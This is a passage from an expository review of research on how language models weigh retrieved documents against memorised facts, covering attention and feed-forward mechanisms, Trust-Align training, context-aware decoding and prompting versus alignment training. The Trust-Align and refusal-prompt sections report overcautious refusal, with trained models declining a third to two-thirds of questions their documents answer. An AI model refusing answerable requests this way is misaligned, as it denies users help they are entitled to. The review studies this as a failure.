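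A model can also copy a remembered answer if it appears in the prompt. Given one sentence that agreed with its memory and one that contradicted it, GPT-2 XL gave the remembered answer 97.6% of the time. Jin and colleagues found that it copied this answer from the supporting sentence instead of recalling it. Such copying may help explain why the models in Xie and colleagues' tests resisted a false passage more often when another passage supported their memory. Copying doesn't easily explain why newer models resist a document after giving their own answer. When Jeripity Venkata put GPT-5.5's earlier answer in the same message, where the model could have copied it, the model hardly resisted.

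### Copying failures in longer answers

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied more realistic output: answers, news summaries and descriptions of data that Llama-2-7B-chat wrote from accurate documents. Human annotators had marked the statements that were unsupported or contradictory. The paper defined two scores, one to estimate how much the model used the documents and one to estimate how much it used its memory.

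The External Context Score starts with the 10% of document tokens that an attention head attends to most. It averages their final-layer numbers into one list, *e*, and compares it with the list *x* for the token the model is generating:

External Context Score = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

The score is high when the new token is close in meaning to the text the head picked out.

The Parametric Knowledge Score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. It converts the numbers at the current position into next-token probabilities before and after that layer, and calculates the difference between them:

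Parametric Knowledge Score = JSD(q_before, q_after)

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For a whole response, the researchers average each score over its tokens.

For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the External Context Score was higher on average in truthful responses than in those with hallucinations. The Parametric Knowledge Score in later layers was higher in responses with hallucinations. Both findings are correlations, and the Parametric Knowledge Score doesn't measure only the recall of facts, because a feed-forward layer can also change a prediction for other reasons, such as fixing the grammar. Truthful responses to questions the model could answer without documents also had lower Parametric Knowledge Scores than hallucinated responses, although the model clearly had relevant knowledge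 to recall.

To test for a causal effect, Sun and colleagues scrambled the attention of 32 heads that tend to copy text and, in a second test, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes lowered the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did, so these components matter for writing a truthful response. But a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation, so the second test doesn't show that excess feed-forward output causes the model's ordinary errors.

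In 77.5% of the hallucination cases they checked, GPT-4o judged that the attention heads had attended to the right part of the document. The model found the relevant text but then lost or distorted the information while producing the answer. A firmer instruction to consult the documents would not obviously help, because the model had already done so.

Combining the two scores gave a modestly better hallucination detector. For a randomly chosen pair of responses, one with a hallucination and one without, it ranked them correctly about 75% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 82% for Llama-2-13B, compared with 73% and 81% for the best earlier methods.

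### Suppressing feed-forward layers

Huang, Liu and colleagues (*ParamMute*, 2025) tried to reduce recall directly. They measured the share of active units in each feed-forward layer of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and found that layers 20 to 29 were more active for "unfaithful" responses than for "faithful" ones. Suppressing the layers they selected made the unfaithful responses less probable.

The labels weaken this part of the evidence. According to the paper, each response was the answer the model gave most often without a document, and it was labeled unfaithful if it contradicted the document. The comparison is therefore between remembered answers that contradict the document and remembered answers that match it, not directly between a model that ignores a document and one that uses it.

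Huang and colleagues' test of suppression itself is more informative. They switched off eight feed-forward layers completely, and their full method also trained the model to prefer the document. They tested the model on questions where its remembered answer contradicted accurate evidence. The table averages results over six datasets. Some replies gave neither the remembered answer nor the document's.

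| Method | Gave the document's answer | Gave the remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG prompt | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Prompt asking for an answer based on the text | 62.2% | 10.0% |
| Opinion-based prompt with instruction | 55.6% | 7.9% |
| Suppression alone | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training alone | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Suppression and training | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Suppression alone reduced remembered answers and increased faithful ones. The opinion-based prompt also reduced remembered answers, but faithful answers fell by even more, so stopping a model from using its memory doesn't guarantee that it will use the document correctly. After the extra training, suppression reduced remembered answers by less than one further percentage point and barely changed faithful ones.

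Suppression also made the correct answer more unexpected to the model, as measured by perplexity, even when the model had the document. Without the document, perplexity rose from 28 to 262, as it should if those layers hold memory. With the document, it rose from 7 to 47, so the layers evidently help the model use documents as well as recall facts. Suppression can lower the probability of every candidate answer and still change which one ranks first.

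The studies also disagree about where in the model recall happens. Jin and colleagues found that blocking late feed-forward layers had little or no effect on GPT-2 XL's answers, while *ReDeEP* and *ParamMute* both link recall to later ones. The difference may come from the models or the tasks, since naming a capital is much simpler than writing a summary. Attention heads can also recall facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies one that can turn a country's name into its capital by itself.

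### Heads that change roles

The names "memory head" and "context head" suggest that each head has a fixed role. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested this in Gemma-2b with two sets of prompts, one containing a single false sentence and the other a coherent paragraph supporting the false claim.

Fouilhé and colleagues picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single sentence. When a persuasive paragraph replaced the sentence, removing two of the four lowered that probability. Removing one of these two had raised it by 0.13 with the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. They describe this as a role change after a slight change in the conflict, though replacing a sentence with a persuasive paragraph is a substantial change. A developer who removes a head because of its effect with one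 kind of document could make the model less faithful to another kind.

The gains from removing individual heads didn't add up when the researchers removed several together. In the test that aimed to recover the remembered answer despite a false paragraph, removing the best single head raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head changes what later components receive, which may change how they behave. The sum in the Poland example correctly describes one run of the model, but changing one term can change the others.

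Li and colleagues also show mathematically how one head can do both jobs. Their simplified model has two layers and learns two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a cue. When a prompt triggers both, the model gives the remembered answer if

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and the copied answer otherwise. C₁ and C₂ are how strongly attention favours the word to copy and the subject of the fact. C₃ and C₄ are how much each then adds to the score of its answer. All four belong to the same head in the second layer, and ordinary training can produce such a head, at least in a simplified setting. Whether it acts as a memory head or a context head depends on the prompt.

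Their method, JuICE, allows for this. It selects heads that help across several kinds of conflict, runs the model once to record their outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of those outputs. On altered passages from Natural Questions, JuICE raised LLaMA3-8B's use of the document from 18.5% to 35.3%, only slightly above the 33.4% reached with a prompt. The difference was much larger for Gemma-2b, which went from 38.7% to 58.4% with JuICE but only to 40.9% with a prompt.

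### Naming a subject and showing a picture of it

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found evidence that a document can weaken a model's recall as well as outweigh it. They gave a false written statement, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, to models that handle text and images, then asked a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it.

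For questions about which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer 2.2% of the time when the question named the building and 83.0% of the time when it showed a picture of the building instead. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rate rose from 35.2% to 55.5%. The gap was small or absent for some other questions, such as those about birth years, and Gemma-3-27B showed little gap on any of them. The prompt told the models to use both the context and their own knowledge, so these rates don't measure how well the models follow an instruction to use only the document.

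The researchers then looked for the cause in smaller models from each family. When they blocked attention from the subject's name to the document, the models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. Restoring the feed-forward outputs from a normal run largely cancelled this shift. Attention to the document had therefore been suppressing recall in the feed-forward layers. Blocking attention in the same way made little difference for pictures.

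Paraselli and colleagues argue that the model takes too many layers to work out what a picture shows, so recall has already happened by the time the document could suppress it. To test this, they copied the numbers representing the picture from a late layer, where the model had identified the subject, into the first layer. The rate of remembered answers fell towards the rate for named subjects. This is strong causal evidence because providing the identification earlier changed the behaviour as predicted. Asking the models to reason step by step did not close the gap, which remained between 16 and 31 points in the three models tested.

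For text, this resembles the row in the Poland table where the instruction weakens recall, except that here the document weakens it. The fact remains in the weights, but the model recalls it less strongly while answering that question.

### How far the findings carry to frontier models

The main experiments on internal components used models with 13 billion weights or fewer, and several used models that hadn't been trained as assistants. Outsiders can't run these experiments on GPT-5.5 or Claude because they don't have access to the weights. Frontier models probably share the basic design, in which attention and feed-forward layers add to a running total, so the idea of competing contributions should still apply. But the particular heads and layers involved will be different, and their relative strength may differ greatly. The contrast between Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B shows how much can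 change even within one family.

One result suggests that conflicts with memory show up more clearly inside larger models. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares the internal activity of Qwen models when they read statements that agree with their memory and statements that contradict it. On the divergence measure that *ReDeEP* also uses, the largest difference at any measured layer rose from 0.34 in the model with 0.6 billion weights to 0.70 in the one with 32 billion. Irrelevant passages made the distinction less clear. This is a correlation, and the models don't necessarily use this difference when they answer.

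Without being told to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 follow almost any single sentence that contradicts their memory, so in simple cases the document already outweighs memory in these models. Nobody can tell from their answers whether the two copy from the document more strongly than older models, recall from memory less strongly, or both.

### Why this doesn't explain the failure to refuse

The idea of competing scores helps explain why the same instruction can succeed with an obscure fact and fail with a famous one, since the model's memory of the famous fact is stronger. It also fits the finding that a model's confidence predicts its resistance to a document. But the idea covers only the choice between two available answers. It doesn't explain why a model can use the right passage and still get the answer wrong, or how it decides whether to answer at all.

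If the document doesn't mention Poland's capital, the context heads have no city to copy, and Warsaw may win with a score of 4. To decline, the model needs a third candidate, the opening words of a refusal, to score higher. Suppose a refusal prompt gives those words a score of 5 on every question. The model then correctly declines when the answer from memory scores only 4, and correctly answers when a plain statement in the document gives London a score of 6. But it wrongly refuses when the document states the answer indirectly and it scores only 4.5, and wrongly answers from memory when a famous fact scores 7.

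A stronger prompt that raises the refusal's score to 8 would stop the answer from memory, but the model would then also refuse the question that the document answers. LLaMA-2-7b's refusal of every ASQA question in Song and colleagues' test looks like this. To avoid both errors, the refusal's score has to rise only when the document lacks the answer, so some part of the model has to detect when the answer is missing. The experiments on memory heads, context heads and feed-forward layers don't identify that part, because their documents always contained an answer.

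## Does training work better than prompting?

For small models, training works better than prompting if the training examples show both when to answer and when to decline. Song and colleagues' training method, Trust-Align, brought a model with 8 billion weights about level with a prompted GPT-4 on one set of questions and well ahead of it on another. But the trained model refused to answer between a third and two-thirds of the questions whose answers were in its documents. Ordinary training in following instructions, by contrast, can make a model rely less on documents. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 30 billion weights, so it doesn't show how much training would improve the leading models of 2026.

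### How ordinary instruction training can weaken the use of documents

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant through instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning it on requests paired with good responses. Some requests include a document, such as a travel itinerary with a question about the trip's total price, so this training should make a model better at using documents.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that instruction tuning makes models more faithful to the text they are given, but only at first. They repeatedly tested three open models with about 7 billion weights during instruction tuning on three public datasets, using text that contradicted what the models had memorized. One test used altered biographies of 500 real people, another used invented accounts of world events, and a third asked for a famous saying with the wrong ending,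 such as "Absence makes the heart grow" followed by "heavy".

On the world-events test, Llama-2-7B gave the passage's answer 40% of the time before instruction tuning and almost 90% early in tuning, but the rate then declined. In the paper's main example, the rate rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The model lost most of its early gain but still ended slightly above where it started.

Scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension kept rising during the decline, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed it. Prompting the model to prioritize the passage over its memory didn't prevent the decline.

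To find the cause of the decline, the researchers removed different groups of examples from the training data. Removing every example that named a country or its capital made no difference on a test about false capitals, so the model hadn't simply memorised the facts in the test. Keeping only the examples that came with a document didn't help either. The decline appeared even when they trained the model on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word. The decline nearly vanished when they removed the quarter of the examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the document.

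Those are the examples a model can answer from memory. Suppose the request is "Lionel Messi plays for which country?" and the document is an overview of his career. A model that remembers the answer can give it without reading the document, and training still rewards it. But a model can't rank players by their scores without reading the table of scores.

Goyal and colleagues' explanation depends on the order in which a model learns from these two kinds of example. Training changes the weights most where the model's errors are largest. At first, the largest errors are on requests that require the document, so training pushes the model towards reading. Once the model handles those well, most of the remaining pressure comes from examples like the one about Messi, where relying more on memory can reduce the error further. The researchers proved that this can happen in a simplified model with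 one layer. They measured its preference for the document as

M = p(document's answer) / [p(document's answer) + p(remembered answer)]

and showed that M rises after the first training step and falls after the second. Real models have many layers and train for thousands of steps, so the experiments that removed examples are stronger evidence.

Zhou and colleagues' factual demonstrations had the same flaw, since a model could answer them without reading the passage.

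Instruction tuning can also make a model attend less to the user's text. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long, irrelevant text. They asked eight open models to find it, before and after the models' developers had instruction-tuned them, and most made more errors after tuning. The tuned models made fewer errors when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it.

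The tuned models could therefore still find the sentence, but the template made them less likely to do so. It also shifted attention from the user's text towards the assistant's in the attention heads that Wang and colleagues examined. Forcing attention back to the user's text raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's score to 93.8%, but slightly lowered its score on a reading test that also required arithmetic. The effect is only a few percentage points in these models, and Llama 3 and Gemma 2 made no errors on texts shorter than 4,000 tokens.

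To fix this, they added a special marker to training requests whose answers depended on the user's text. After this training, a developer can put the marker in a prompt to make the model focus on the document. The marker works like a grounding instruction, except that the model has been trained on thousands of examples of its use. Models trained this way did better on tasks that required the document and about as well as before on general ones.

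### Can training for faithfulness weaken other abilities?

A model trained only to answer from documents can become worse at other tasks. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with two early open models. They first trained LLaMA-7B to summarise documents and answer questions from them, then instruction-tuned it on conversations without documents. The second stage raised GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed open-ended instructions from 0.30 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the faithfulness of its summaries and full-sentence answers from 0.82 to 0.55.

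Faithfulness fell even though the prompts for the document tasks included the sentence "Do not include new information beyond the given passages" in both training and testing. The model's answers had also become longer, which gave it more chances to add something unsupported, but scores fell substantially for short answers too.

Wu and colleagues then reversed the order and trained Vicuna-7B, which already followed instructions, on the document tasks. The table compares this with two ways of combining the goals.

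| Training added to Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, summaries and full-sentence answers | Faithfulness, short extracted answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Document tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Document tasks mixed with general instructions | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| The same mixture, then 2,000 selected answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Training on document tasks alone greatly improved faithfulness but cut the instruction-following score by more than a third. The original Vicuna's score of 0.10 understates its performance, because the test credited only exact phrases copied from the passage, and Vicuna often didn't answer in that format.

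Mixing the two kinds of data avoided most of the damage. For the last row, the researchers had the mixed-data model write several answers to each request, scored them automatically, and trained it further on the best ones. This raised faithfulness again without lowering the instruction-following score. Some of that gain may be superficial, since the same kinds of automatic scorer chose the training answers and graded the final test. But the mixed-data result alone shows that a developer can make a model more faithful without giving up much general ability.

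### How Trust-Align teaches a model when to answer

Training a model to answer from documents doesn't always include training it to decline. Trust-Align trains models to do both, using pairs of responses, one to prefer and one to avoid.

Song and colleagues began with about 10,000 questions from the training portions of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, favouring those that are hard to answer without extra information. They retrieved 100 documents for each question and combined relevant and irrelevant ones in different ways to produce about 70,000 examples, each pairing a question with a set of documents. The same question could appear once with documents that contained the answer and again with similar documents that lacked it, so the model had to check the documents to determine whether to decline. The demonstrations in their prompts did not include this contrast.

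GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers from claims that the documents supported, and a program added the citations. When the documents lacked the answer, the preferred response was a refusal. To get realistic bad responses, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7b on the original datasets, ran it on all 70,000 items and collected its mistakes. At least one of five types of error appeared in 40,985 responses.

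| Error | Responses with this error |
|---|---|
| Left out or misstated claims that the answer should contain | 14,783 |
| Answered when the documents lacked the answer | 13,067 |
| Added redundant citations | 12,656 |
| Cited documents that didn't support the statement | 9,592 |
| Refused when the documents contained the answer | 8,786 |

They ranked these responses by a weighted sum of their errors and kept roughly the worse half, which left 19,000 pairs. Then they trained each model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred response *r*⁺ and a rejected one *r*⁻, DPO adjusts the weights to reduce

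−log σ( β · [ log( π(r⁺) / π₀(r⁺) ) − log( π(r⁻) / π₀(r⁻) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability it gave before DPO. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how sharply the result responds to a change. The quantity shrinks when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose the passages about *Brown v. Board of Education* mention only the hearing in December 1953. The preferred response is then the apology and the rejected one might be "1954", so training makes the apology more likely for those passages. If the passages give the date of the ruling, the two responses swap roles.

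### How much Trust-Align improved the models

Song and colleagues used Trust-Align to train nine open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and tested each on three sets of questions, giving 27 combinations of model and question set. The Trust-Align model had the highest Trust-Score, the average of the refusal, correctness and citation scores, in 26 of them. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7b on ELI5, where FRONT, an earlier method that trains models to cite documents, scored 46.34 and Trust-Align scored 45.04.

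| Model and method | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8b, default prompt | 58.50 | 20.38 | 29.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8b, refusal prompt | 39.36 | 24.92 | 14.74 |
| LLaMA-3-8b, fine-tuned on preferred responses only | 66.45 | 50.99 | 44.83 |
| LLaMA-3-8b, Trust-Align | 69.23 | 54.95 | 44.87 |
| GPT-4, refusal prompt | 69.72 | 40.35 | 49.33 |

The paper's main comparison uses the refusal prompt, which overstates the gain from training for this model on two of the three sets. On ASQA, Trust-Align beat the refusal prompt by 30 points but the default prompt by only 11. Trust-Align still beat the better of the two prompts by at least 10 points on every set. The gain was smaller for models that already responded well to the refusal prompt, such as Qwen-2.5-7b, which went from 62.91 to 68.28 on ASQA.

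Most of LLaMA-3-8b's improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, with no rejected ones to compare. DPO added 3 to 4 points on ASQA and QAMPARI and almost nothing on ELI5. When the researchers left out the pairs aimed at answer, citation or refusal errors, LLaMA-2-7b's score on ASQA fell by only 1.3 to 1.5 points.

Removing every unanswerable question from the training data did far more harm. LLaMA-3-8b's score on ASQA dropped from 69.23 to 59.03, and LLaMA-2-7b's from 67.51 to 56.10. Both models then answered all 948 questions, although the documents lacked the answer to 338 of them. The untrained versions had answered almost none under the refusal prompt. Training the models to answer and cite well made them answer more questions, but evidently didn't teach them when to decline.

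### Is the trained model better than a prompted GPT-4?

The trained LLaMA-3-8b and the prompted GPT-4 scored almost the same on ASQA but made different mistakes. Each model's refusal counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Questions | Model | Correct refusals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | GPT-4 | 98 of 338 | 27 of 610 |
| ASQA | Trained LLaMA-3-8b | 219 of 338 | 194 of 610 |
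| QAMPARI | GPT-4 | 263 of 705 | 3 of 295 |
| QAMPARI | Trained LLaMA-3-8b | 628 of 705 | 148 of 295 |
| ELI5 | GPT-4 | 362 of 793 | 23 of 207 |
| ELI5 | Trained LLaMA-3-8b | 711 of 793 | 134 of 207 |

The trained model correctly refused about twice as many unanswerable questions, but it also refused 32% of the answerable ones on ASQA, 50% on QAMPARI and 65% on ELI5. A legal team that would rather get no answer than an unsupported one might accept this, but a customer-support desk probably wouldn't, because it could turn away half the customers whose answer was in its files. The small model may not be better than GPT-4 at recognising missing evidence, since it refused more often whether or not the documents had the answer.

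The comparison also gave the trained model an advantage. Its training questions came from the same three datasets as the test questions, and the same program labelled the questions in both sets as answerable or unanswerable. LLaMA-3-8b could learn from thousands of examples what counted as sufficient evidence in the test, while GPT-4 had only a one-sentence rule. This advantage matters most on ELI5, where the labels are least reliable.

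On ExpertQA, a fourth dataset that wasn't used in training, the trained LLaMA-3-8b scored 54.85 and GPT-4 scored 54.69, so the method isn't limited to the kinds of question used in training. But the trained model answered only 16% of the questions, although about twice that share were answerable.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the preferred responses and tested it on ExpertQA. The share of questions it answered fell from 66% to 37%, closer to the roughly 31% that were answerable. Its refusal and citation scores each rose by about 7 points, but a 14-point drop in its correctness score largely offset these gains. The three scores average 53.9 before training and 54.2 after, although the published totals are 51.2 and 53.8.

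Training reduced the use of memory but didn't eliminate it. S_param measures correct claims that the documents couldn't have supplied. On questions whose documents lacked the answer, it was 8.7% for the trained LLaMA-3-8b and 12.7% for GPT-4 on ASQA, and 9.0% and 13.1% on QAMPARI. These averages cover only the questions each model answered, so they don't include the benefit of answering fewer questions.

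### Training on altered documents

If examples that a model can answer from memory weaken its use of documents, a natural remedy is to train it on examples where memory gives the wrong answer. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, built 99,094 such examples, about 79,000 of them for training. They took questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA, found the answer in each passage, and replaced it with another name, date or number of the same type. In one altered passage, the Virgin Mary reportedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858 to "Kiyomori" instead of Saint Bernadette Soubirous, and the model should learn to answer "Kiyomori".

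The process took about five and a half hours on an ordinary computer. It worked for 57% of the original questions, and most of the failures were questions whose answers weren't recognisable names, dates or numbers. A model trained on the dataset therefore learns to follow altered facts, but not altered explanations or yes-or-no answers.

Some passages also no longer make sense. After a program replaced "Chicago" with "Amritsar", one passage described a man born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentioned "the Amritsar White Sox". In another published example, the model should answer that the rufiyaa is the currency of Sri Lanka, but the excerpt from the altered passage still names the Maldives. Training on this example could reward the model for contradicting the passage. Ju and colleagues report that 200 sampled passages passed all their checks, but those samples came only from SQuAD, while the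 Maldives example comes from TriviaQA.

Goyal and colleagues tested this kind of data by adding altered passages to Alpaca, one of their instruction-tuning datasets, in an amount equal to 10% of its size. The trained model followed the altered biographies more often, but it was no better at giving famous sayings the wrong ending when told to. This suggests that it had learned to follow passages resembling the training examples, but not to put the prompt ahead of memory in general.

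Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions also fell from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues attribute this drop to the altered examples, which discourage answers that match known facts, though those answers are correct in SQuAD. When the altered passages made up only 1% of a larger dataset, SQuAD accuracy didn't change significantly, but the model's reliance on the passages still declined. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* describes a later method that also adds examples with altered facts to its training data for the same reason.

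Every example in Faithfulness-QA has an answer in its passage. Trust-Align's results without unanswerable questions suggest that training a model only on such data would make it more likely to answer even when the passage lacks the answer. A developer could easily add unanswerable examples by pairing a question with a passage on the same subject that doesn't mention the answer.

### Changing how the model chooses words

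Another approach leaves the weights alone and changes how the model picks each token. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice at every step, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. For each possible next token *y*, it calculates

adjusted score(y) = (1 + α) · score with document(y) − α · score without document(y)

The constant α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The adjustment raises a token's score if the document made the token more likely and lowers it if the document made the token less likely.

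The example below uses invented scores and the false document that names London as the capital of Poland, with α = 1 and only two possible answers.

| | London's score | Warsaw's score | Probability of London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| With the document | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| After the adjustment | 6 | 4 | 88% |

The document raised London's score from 0 to 3, still below the 4 for Warsaw, the answer from the model's memory. The adjustment adds that rise a second time, giving London 2 × 3 − 0 = 6. Warsaw stays at 2 × 4 − 4 = 4 because the document didn't change its score.

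The method has the same weakness as strengthening the context heads. If the document doesn't mention Poland's capital, both runs give roughly the same scores, so the adjustment does almost nothing and the model still answers "Warsaw". The method also magnifies whatever the document adds, whether it is a correction or a mistake.

Goyal and colleagues write that methods of this kind have brought only limited gains, especially in instruction-tuned models. Running the model twice also roughly doubles the computation for each token. Developers also need the model's scores for all likely tokens, which providers of closed models usually don't share in full. ParamMute, which switches off feed-forward layers, requires even more access. Someone using a closed model may have only the prompt and whatever fine-tuning service the provider offers.

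### Greater trust in wrong documents

A model that learns to rely on documents will also rely on bad ones. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, measured this in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law or psychology. Every training question came with eight documents. None, four or all eight were from the question's field, and any others came from the remaining fields. This varied the amount of useful material without changing the number of documents.

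The researchers then tested the models on new questions. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but significantly worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents. The pattern appeared across model sizes and subjects, and a separate check showed that a change in prompt format didn't explain the worse results.

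These losses are serious for a system that combines documents with the model's memory, or one that takes its documents from the open web. They matter less in a system restricted to its documents. There, a model that follows a wrong document is still faithful, and lower accuracy without documents doesn't matter as long as the model declines to answer.

Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model has less reason to store information in its weights if it can read the same information in the prompt. Let I(ρ) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for the model's average error to stay at or below ρ. They prove that

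I(ρ) with a longer context ≤ I(ρ) with a shorter context

A model given extra text can ignore it and do whatever a model without that text does, so it never needs to store more. This proof shows that a model could store less, but not that training will make it do so. The fine-tuning results suggest that training does have this effect, as do measurements showing that relevant documents shifted the weight changes from feed-forward layers towards attention.

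Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, found that training with documents can make a model rely on them less. The results probably differ because of what the models already knew. Many of Goyal and colleagues' training examples had answers the model could recall, so training strengthened recall. Uzunoglu and colleagues used difficult questions with documents that helped answer them, so the model learned to use the documents more. Fine-tuning a model on questions about a company's own files would be closer to Uzunoglu and colleagues' setup, because the model can't have memorised the answers. Adding thousands of questions about famous people and places could weaken the model's use of documents, even if every question came with an accurate passage.

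## What does this show about prompting as a way to align behaviour?

Aligning a language model means getting it to behave as its developers and users intend, including in situations they didn't foresee. The RAG evidence suggests that prompts are good at selecting behaviours the model already learned in training, but unreliable at adding ones it didn't. Results from experiments outside RAG mostly support this. Training is also unreliable, because it often changes a model's behaviour only in situations that resemble the training examples.

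### From retrieved documents to a general claim

The argument has six steps:

1. Answering only from the documents is a small case of alignment, because a developer specifies a behaviour and the model may do something else.
2. Prompts don't reliably produce this behaviour.
3. They fail because the model lacks an ability that the behaviour requires.
4. Training can supply that ability.
5. A prompt therefore selects among behaviours that training has made available, and can't reliably install a missing one.
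6. The same limit applies to other behaviour that developers care about, such as honesty.

Prompting did not work reliably on the models that Song and colleagues tested in 2024. Newer models follow a document-only instruction almost perfectly in simple conflicts, but they are less reliable in long answers and when passages nearly answer the question.

It is less clear whether the models lacked an ability. LLaMA-2-7b could both answer and refuse, but it didn't match its choice to the passages. It may have lacked the ability to do so, or perhaps the model was weak and the examples were badly chosen, since apparently neither of Song and colleagues' demonstrations showed a refusal. In Zhou and colleagues' small test, a prompt alone got the more capable text-davinci-003 to decline selectively.

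A prompt can also fail to bring out an ability that the model has, so a failed prompt is not enough to show that the ability is missing. Jin and colleagues' prompt almost never got LLaMA2-7B to follow a passage that contradicted the model's memory, but switching off some of its attention heads usually did.

Trust-Align's gains are evidence that training can teach a model to stay faithful to retrieved documents. However, the trained model often refuses questions that the documents do answer, so it is unclear how much of this ability it learned.

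If the early failures came from weak models, better models should follow the prompt, and in simple cases they now do. A defender of the argument can reply that the 2026 models learned to do this in training, so the prompt only selects a behaviour they already have. That is probably right, since developers train their assistants extensively to follow instructions. But if every successful prompt counts as selecting a behaviour and every unsuccessful one as failing to install one, no result could count against the argument. A fair test has to establish what a model learned in training before anyone tries the prompt.

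### Three examples in place of alignment training

One way to separate the effects of prompting from those of training is to prompt a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Given a question, a base model may repeat it or add more questions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued that a short prompt could do much of what alignment training does.

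To measure how much that training changes, they first had Llama-2-7b's chat version reply to 1,000 requests, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token the chat version chose. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", and words that introduce a warning or refusal.

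These figures make training look more superficial than it is. At each position, the base model was given everything the chat version had already written. Once a reply has begun with "Sorry", the base model can easily predict the rest of the refusal, so training that changes only the first word can still turn an answer into a refusal.

Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt uses about 1,000 tokens to describe a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and give three sample exchanges. In one, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the reply explains the ethical problem and suggests constructive alternatives. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the models' replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

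With URIAL, the Llama-2-70b base model averaged 4.74, slightly above the 4.67 of the official chat version, which Meta had trained with human feedback. Mistral-7b scored 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 after its developer's training. Llama-2-7b did slightly worse with URIAL than with training, at 4.33 against 4.47. URIAL also raised Llama-2-70b's safety rating from 1.50 to 4.96. But Lin and colleagues cautioned that coding, mathematics and work as an agent might still require training.

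*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The table compares base models using URIAL with the versions their developers trained as assistants.

| Model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, trained | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, trained |
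|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched training only on the first reply, and only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. The gap between prompting and training was much larger for newer or stronger models. This may be partly because developers had improved how they trained models, since the prompted Llama-3-70B gave slightly better first replies than the prompted Llama-2-70B.

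The second replies were weak partly because each example had only one turn. When Zhao and colleagues used two-turn examples and added three more, Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score rose from 5.31 to 6.71, closing more than half of the gap to the trained version.

Better examples also improved the first reply. The researchers tried 100 candidates, kept those that raised the score most, and brought Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.81 by adding three. This closed about two-thirds of the gap, although they chose the examples using the same test, which inflates the result. Adding random high-quality examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. Badly chosen examples therefore explain much of prompting's shortfall here, but not all of it.

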